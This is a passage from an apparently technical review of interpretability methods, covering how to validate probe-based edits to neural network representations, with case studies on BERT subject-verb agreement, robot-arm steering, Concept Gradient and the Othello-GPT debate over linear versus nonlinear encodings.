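where m is the largest possible distance from P. For example, if an edit changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), then δ = 0.3, m = 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67.

Canby and colleagues average completeness (C) and selectivity (S) over many test vectors and call the harmonic mean of the two averages, 2CS/(C + S), the edit's reliability. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero. An ordinary average would give it about 0.5.

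Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where it has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The edits were meant to switch the number of the subject ("boy") without affecting the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). In ordinary text the two are correlated, so a probe for one can partly rely on the other. They therefore selected the validation probes' training sentences so that the two were independent. They left the correlation in the editing probes' data, since it's often impossible to remove in practice.

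Three of the methods (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) attack an MLP probe while limiting how far each coordinate can move. AlterRep fits a series of linear classifiers and moves the vector to the wanted side of each one. INLP and RLACE use linear projections to erase the subject's number, so the validation probe should ideally assign singular and plural equal probability. The table gives each method's scores in BERT's last layer, at the strength where the method was most reliable.

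| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MLP probe, switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | MLP probe, switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | MLP probe, switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | Linear, switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | Linear, erase | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erase | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, but all three MLP methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9. FGSM and PGD in layer 4 achieved the best balance of completeness and selectivity of any method in any layer.

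This might mean that BERT encodes the subject's number less linearly in its earlier layers, but AlterRep and the MLP methods also differ in how they move the vector and what limits they place on the move, not just in the type of probe. Davies and colleagues suggest running the same gradient attack on a linear probe and an MLP probe, which would be a cleaner comparison.

Canby and colleagues also checked whether BERT still chose the correct verb. After AlterRep edits to the last layer, accuracy fell from 98.6% to nearly zero at most strengths. There were only two options, so random damage would probably have left accuracy much nearer 50%. The drop is therefore good evidence that AlterRep switched the grammatical number. The MLP methods could lower accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. The behavioural test covered only the last layer, so the evidence that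 MLP edits work better in earlier layers comes entirely from validation probes.

### Faults that both probes can share

A validation probe uses a different random seed and training sample from the editing probe, but both learn only from real codes. In the earlier example where z₂ copies z₁, adding 1 to z₂ would raise both probes' predictions by about ½ if they were trained with slight weight decay, but the decoded property would not change. Fresh training data would not help, because z₂ would still copy z₁.

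Validating with a different type of probe can expose some shared faults, but it can also change the scores. When Canby and colleagues used linear validation probes instead of MLPs, the methods ranked much the same in each layer, but AlterRep's selectivity and its lead in the later layers both fell. They expected this because an MLP can still use nonlinearly encoded information after a linear edit. It therefore makes sense to report results with both types.

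A validation probe may also be wrong about edited vectors because it was trained only on unedited ones. Changing "boy" to "boys" should give a vector similar to those of real sentences, but erasing grammatical number may not, because no English sentence has a subject without one. Canby and colleagues think this may explain why the erasing methods had such low completeness.

### Measuring the output

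Measuring the decoded output with a tool that does not depend on the latent space, such as RDKit, avoids these faults. An image classifier is less reliable because unrealistic images can confuse it too, as Doubinsky and colleagues found with some of their edited faces.

Properties other than the target are also worth measuring. Even when Langevin and colleagues' control classifiers agreed with the first classifier, some of the resulting molecules were clearly unsuitable as drugs, with features such as long chains joined by sulphur–sulphur bonds.

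The strongest test compares the network's behaviour with a known correct result. Brodjian and colleagues could do this because their simulators calculate what should follow each edit. They counted an edit as successful only if its Edit Index was at least 0.4 and the error over the whole output fell by at least a quarter. This rule excludes edits that fix the part that should change but ruin the rest.

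They also trained models on simplified versions of Othello. In one version, players could place a token next to any of their own tokens, and tokens never changed colour. A linear probe made 1.2% as many errors about the board as a baseline that always guessed each square's most common state. Colour still determined which moves were legal, yet edits to a token's colour failed. The Edit Index was −0.23 with the linear probe and −0.96 with the MLP's gradient, the same as with no edit. In standard Othello, both methods had scored above 0.8.

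### Random and global directions

An edit that changes the output needs to be compared with edits of the same size in random directions, which show how much any disturbance of that size would do. Davies and colleagues limited their edits to 0.1 per coordinate partly because even random shifts of 0.3 did considerable damage. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a steering adapter trained by reinforcement learning earned more reward during training, but on 12 held-out tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

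The comparison must use the decoded property or the network's behaviour. On the probe's own score, the gradient wins by construction.

A local direction should also beat the best global direction at the same displacement. Candidates include the linear probe's weights, its pattern, the difference between class means, and the MLP's mean gradient. Choosing among them on codes outside the final test keeps the comparison fair. Another useful control is to shuffle the local directions, so that each code moves along a direction computed for a different code. If the edits work just as well, adapting the direction to the code made no difference.

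Comparing methods at equal probe scores can hide large differences in how far they move the representation. In *RAPTOR*, the median strength needed to reach the chosen probe probability was between about 4 and 12, depending on the setting, but the maximum was 249.

To compare side effects, one can instead match the methods' success rates on the output. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, setting each method's strength so that it changes the target attribute 40% of the time. In the test that covered all attributes, the paper's own method changed what the model called the object a quarter as often as a trained linear probe did.

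### Steering a robot through its action head

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared several directions at equal displacement and measured the physical results in a simulator. It studied OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A small network called the action head turns the model's last internal vectors into the next eight actions. The task was to put two mugs on two plates.

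Their main probe predicts how much a planned sequence of actions will change a quantity, such as a mug's height. Write this prediction as q(z, u), where z is the internal vector and u is the sequence of actions. The action head computes u from z, so differentiating the prediction with respect to z gives two terms:

dq/dz = ∂q/∂z + (∂u/∂z)ᵀ ∂q/∂u.

The first term treats z as information about the physical scene, but editing z does not move the mugs, so this term does not correspond to a real effect. The second term follows the edit through the action head to the actions and then to their predicted result. Jeong and colleagues tested each term separately.

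They also tested the static direction, which comes from a linear probe for the quantity's current value, and three random directions. As a benchmark, they estimated the best local direction by making small changes to the internal vector and running the simulator after each change. This search covered the 32 directions in which the vectors varied most.

The table gives the median effect, in millimetres, of moving from one end of the tested range to the other. The range extended 4% of the vector's length to either side of the original. Positive numbers mean the property changed in the intended direction, towards a greater height or a shorter distance.

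| Quantity | Simulator gradient | Probe through action head | Probe alone | Static probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
| White mug's height | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Yellow mug's height | 11.6 | 11.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| White mug to its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Yellow mug to its plate | 12.4 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
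| Gripper to white mug | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gripper to yellow mug | 9.4 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | −0.4 |

The direction through the action head worked about as well as the simulator's gradient, and its median cosine with that gradient was at least 0.98 for every quantity. Moving along it raised the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 test situations. In the other two, the probe mispredicted the effect of the changed actions. Jeong and colleagues point out that a high R² on the data does not rule out such errors.

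The static probe predicted the white mug's current height with an R² of 0.956, but moving the vector along the probe's direction lowered the mug. This may be because the edited vector represents the mug as already higher, so the model lifts it less. Jeong and colleagues mention a similar explanation but did not test it.

They also applied the edit every time the model planned new actions, for 2.4 seconds in total. The gripper ended 9 cm from the white mug when they steered towards it, 11.8 cm away without steering, and 20 cm away when they steered in the opposite direction. When they steered towards the yellow mug, the gripper moved slightly closer to it but still headed for the white one, as the task required.

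These results come from one model and one task, in situations where the choice of actions mattered most. The probe also had unusually informative training data. Jeong and colleagues tried 32 action sequences in each of 404 situations, so the probe could learn the effects of changing the actions. An ordinary probe learns only from codes that the network produces by itself.

### Relating a concept to the network's output

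Bai and colleagues' Concept Gradient also combines a probe's gradient with the network's own. It estimates how much a network's output f changes when a concept g rises by one unit:

∇f·∇g / ‖∇g‖².

Here g is a nonlinear probe for the concept. To a first approximation, the shortest move that raises g by 1 is ∇g/‖∇g‖², and the dot product of this move with ∇f is the resulting change in f.

For example, let f = x₂ and g = x₁ + x₂. The gradients are (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the Concept Gradient is 1/2. This is how much f rises if g rises by 1 through the shortest move, (½, ½). But the move (1, 0) also raises g by 1 and leaves f unchanged, while (0, 1) raises both by 1. The value 1/2 therefore depends on an assumption about how the concept changes, which can't be derived from f and g.

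Bai and colleagues prove that, for a single concept, every smooth way of raising g at unit rate starts in the direction ∇g/‖∇g‖² plus some vector perpendicular to ∇g. They set the perpendicular part to zero, which gives the shortest move and which they consider the natural choice for explaining a prediction. But the shortest move, like the steepest direction, depends on the units of the coordinates. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with standard deviations of 3 and 1, measuring each coordinate in standard deviations changes the shortest move to (0.9, 0.1) in the original units and lowers the estimated effect on f from 0.5 to 0.1.

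With several concepts, the answer also depends on which ones stay fixed. Bai and colleagues give the example y = x₀ + x₁, with concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Considered alone, c₀ has a Concept Gradient of 1. If c₁ must stay fixed, raising x₀ by 1 requires lowering x₁ by 10, so y falls by 9.

They tested the method on networks that identify bird species, using 112 visible attributes as concepts. For one network, the 30 attributes with the highest Concept Gradients included 98% of those recorded for the bird, compared with 73% for the linear method of Kim and colleagues. When they calculated the effects of all attributes jointly, the figure fell to 31%. They preferred to calculate each attribute's effect separately because the results agreed better with the human labels. But these labels only record which attributes a bird has, so the test does not show how changing an attribute would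 affect the network's prediction.

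## Looking for a missing variable before calling an encoding nonlinear

An MLP probe's local directions can vary because the encoding is curved, or because the probe's labels mix two variables that the network stores separately. In the second case, better labels may reveal a single axis. The best-known example comes from a network trained on the board game Othello.

### An encoding that looked nonlinear

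In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on an 8×8 board. Each new piece must trap a line of the opponent's pieces against another piece of the player's own colour, and the trapped pieces then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played so far and had to predict the next one. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, the top prediction was still illegal just 0.02% of the time, so the network had not simply memorised games.

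Li and colleagues then probed the network's internal vectors for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20% at every layer, while MLP probes reached 1.7% at the best layer. On a network with random weights, both kinds of probe had errors above 25%, so the MLP probes' advantage depended on what the network had learned.

The linear probes had learned very little about colour. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every piece would have an error of half of 47%, or 23.5%. The linear probes' errors ranged from 20.4% to 23.1%.

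To test whether the network used the board state, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time by following the MLP probe's gradient, starting at a middle layer and repeating the edit at every later one. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average error count fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12 with one. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the representation affected the network's predictions and appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

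### Whose piece, not which colour

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how the missing variable was found. Some of the network's neurons were active on every other move. One of them responded to a white piece on D1 and a black piece on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. This makes sense if the network tracks which pieces belong to the player about to move. It predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so ownership is enough to determine which moves are legal.

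Linear probes fitted only to odd moves, or only to even moves, were nearly perfect. The two sets of directions were almost exactly opposite, and each probe worked fairly well on the other player's moves once its output was reversed. According to Nanda, before this result the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the MLP was computing colour from a linear encoding, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, expected a truly nonlinear one.

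In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled every square as mine, yours or empty from the viewpoint of the player to move. A linear probe for these labels was 99.6% accurate at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe for colours and 98.7% for an MLP probe for colours. They then edited the board state by adding the linear probe's vector for the wanted label at each layer. The table gives the average number of errors.

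| Edit | Changing a piece's colour | Erasing a piece |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient steps with the MLP probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding one fixed vector at each layer | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A fixed vector changed colours about as well as the gradient edits did, so the success of those edits was not evidence for a nonlinear encoding.

Nanda and colleagues also found evidence independent of the board probes. Some of the network's attention heads (the components that copy information from earlier moves) used only the moves of the player about to play, and others used only the opponent's.

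### A toy model of turn and ownership

A small model shows how labels can hide an axis. Let t = 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let m = 1 if a piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The piece's colour is then tm, where 1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose the network stores t and m along perpendicular unit vectors u and v:

z = tu + mv.

The function f(z) = (u·z)(v·z) recovers the colour exactly, and its gradient is

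∇f = tv + mu.

| Player to move | Owner | Colour | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black | v + u |
| Black | Yours | White | v − u |
| White | Mine | White | −v + u |
| White | Yours | Black | −v − u |

As with the earlier interaction z₁z₂, if the four cases are equally common, the gradients average to zero and no linear probe can predict colour better than chance. Yet turn and ownership can each be read perfectly along their own axis. Every gradient is 45 degrees from the ownership axis because its components along the turn and ownership axes are equal in size.

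When black is to move, colour equals ownership, so a linear probe for colour fitted only to those positions finds v. A probe fitted only to positions where white is to move finds −v. The model therefore reproduces Nanda's opposite probes.

It can also show how gradient edits might succeed even though the gradient points partly along the turn axis. Suppose we want to turn a black piece white when black is to move. The code starts at (1, 1) in the coordinates (u·z, v·z), and following the gradient downhill leads straight to (0, 0), where the gradient is zero and the edit stalls. Now suppose the network stores the turn three times as strongly, so the code starts at (3, 1) and the colour is (u·z)(v·z)/3. The gradient is then tv + (m/3)u, which is 18 degrees from the ownership axis v. Small downhill steps keep (u·z)² − (v·z)² constant, so the edit follows a curve through (2.83, 0) to (3, −1),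 which is the correct code because the ownership is reversed and the turn is unchanged.

This is a model, not a measurement of Li and colleagues' probe. Nanda speculated that their MLP combined turn and ownership in this way but did not test it. As in the earlier XOR example, a ReLU probe whose gradients all lie along one line, here u + v, could also fit the four codes in the first version of the model.

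### Later tests of the new labels

New labels might give better scores only because they are easier to guess from the input. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by predicting the board from a summary of the moves that ignored every change of colour. The summary recorded whether each square had been played, by whom and how long ago. Predictions from this summary were 80% accurate for the colour labels and 81% for the ownership labels, so the new labels were hardly easier to guess. A linear probe of the network scored 74.5% for colour, less than the summary, but 98.6% for ownership. An MLP probe scored 98.5% for ownership, no better than the linear probe.

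Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for a second copy of the board state. For each square, they removed the two directions that define the linear probe and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three equally common labels. This is good evidence against a second linear copy in that layer, but a linear probe cannot rule out a nonlinear one.

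The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time and found that the linear board state influenced the predicted moves only at layers roughly halfway through the network.

Finding linear axes may not complete the description, because the axes can be related to one another. With three labels for each of 64 squares, the linear probes have 192 directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector q for each label. It scores a combination of square and label as

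rᵀBq,

where the matrix B is a linear function of the network's internal vector. This probe was 99% accurate with only 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Compressing the separate probes to the same size with a standard low-rank approximation gave an accuracy of only 85%, so the shared structure is more specific than low rank.

The square vectors also partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than for probes trained on artificial codes. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself computes with separate square and label vectors. Because B is linear in the internal vector, the score for each square and label still has the same gradient everywhere.

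### A procedure for finding a missing variable

The Othello case suggests four steps to try before calling an encoding nonlinear:

1. Compute the MLP probe's gradients at held-out codes, check that retrained probes agree on them, and look for clusters. In the toy model with the stronger turn signal, gradients for the same player's turn have a cosine of at least 0.8, while those for different players' turns have a cosine of −0.8 or −1.
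2. Look for a variable that predicts which cluster a gradient belongs to. Candidates include anything known about the input other than the property itself, such as its length, its source or the position in a sequence. A small decision tree can search many candidates at once, but its accuracy should come from held-out inputs.
3. Fit a separate linear probe for each value of that variable. If these probes match the MLP, compare their directions. Opposite directions suggest reversing the labels for one group, as in Othello. If the directions are unrelated, each group may need its own axis.
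4. Edit codes along the new axis and measure the network's output. Compare the result with gradient edits of the same size.

The third step alone cannot identify which variable the network uses. In the toy model, colour is linear in ownership once we fix the turn, but also linear in the turn once we fix ownership. Editing can distinguish the two variables because, under the rules of Othello, reversing a piece's ownership can change which moves are legal, while reversing only the turn cannot if every piece keeps its label as mine or yours.

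Besides gradient clusters, individual neurons can provide clues to a missing variable, as they did for Nanda. Sparse autoencoders, which describe each internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions, can also provide clues without labels. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained them on networks that predict Othello and chess moves. One direction in the chess network detected a knight on f3 that belonged to the player to move, so ownership appears in that network too. However, they scored the autoencoders against board properties they had chosen themselves, and they acknowledge that such scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions".

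### Encodings that relabelling has not reduced to one axis

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied the concentric layers mentioned earlier. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. They then tried to replace chosen symbols in each network's memory and counted an edit as successful only if the network repeated the whole altered sequence correctly.

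The first method assumed that each position has its own linear subspace. The second relabelled the memory as pairs of neighbouring symbols, and the third assumed that positions share the same directions but use different scales. The table gives the share of successful edits for networks with different numbers of hidden units.

| Assumed encoding | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
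| One subspace per symbol position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One scale per position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Relabelling worked well for the network with 256 units but failed for the two smallest, which could still repeat at least 95% of sequences. A linear explanation that works for one network can therefore fail for a smaller one trained on the same task.

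A one-dimensional example shows why different scales make a linear probe fail. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, and let z = a + 0.1b. As z increases through its four possible values, −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, b alternates between −1 and 1. A probe for b must therefore rise, fall and rise again, so its gradient changes sign. As with z₁ + z₂² earlier, one fixed edit still works, because adding 0.2 to z always changes b from −1 to 1. For the smallest networks, Csordás and colleagues used similar edits, which added the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position.

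Conditioning would also work in this example, because b is linear in z once we know a. In the recurrent networks, however, it could mean fixing up to eight other symbols. With 30 possible symbols, that gives about 656 billion combinations.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the weekday circle mentioned earlier to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They numbered the days k and fitted a linear probe for the circle's two coordinates, cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7). Then they moved the internal vector to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with the one for the other day.

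The gradient of a probe for the angle around such a circle is perpendicular to the radius, so its direction makes a full turn as you go around the circle. Two linear probes can read the position, but no single axis can put all seven days in order, because any projection rises along one side of the circle and falls along the other. Engels and colleagues therefore distinguish between nonlinear and multi-dimensional features. They agree that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, but describing it takes more than one dimension.

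They also call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if, roughly, some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. In the toy model of Othello, turn and ownership are independent, so the two-dimensional code is reducible. On a circle, the first coordinate limits the second to at most two values, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle does not change this.

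The weekday circle may be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the vector towards the previous day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) instead reports seven separate clusters, and finds that changing the context did not move the vector around the ring. When the vector was moved around the ring artificially, the model's behaviour changed in steps. If the clusters are separate, a probe's gradient between two days would describe a region that contains no real codes, although seven points on a circle would still need two dimensions.

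Other curved features come from quantities that vary continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent their estimates of numerical distributions. They found that a linear description was often inadequate, even when a probe could read a quantity such as the mean locally. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a test of such curves for properties like temperature and hue. The test divides the property's values into bins and moves the internal vector through the average position of each bin in turn, instead of along one straight line.

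### When relabelling can no longer fail

Any curved encoding can be made to look linear if one is free to choose the extra variable or redefine the property. Cutting the weekday circle into short arcs makes each arc nearly linear, but the variable that selects the arc is then just the day. More simply, one can choose any direction w and define the property as w·z, which is linear by construction.

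*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the map from the network's internal vectors to the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily nonlinear. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights.

Nanda and colleagues describe an encoding that could reasonably be called either linear or nonlinear. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that which feature counts as natural may be "in the eye of the beholder".

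The ownership labels are more convincing than an arbitrary relabelling because they could have failed. They depend only on the moves and the rules, not on the network's internal vectors. One two-valued variable, the player to move, was enough to make the colours linear across the whole board. Adding fixed vectors also changed the network's predictions of legal moves in the specific ways the labels implied.

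A new relabelling should face similar tests that it could fail. One can choose the variable on one part of the data, test it on another, and limit how many values it may take. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how often the search succeeds by chance. If no candidate passes, the encoding may still depend on a variable nobody thought to try, so a claim of nonlinearity should list the variables tested.
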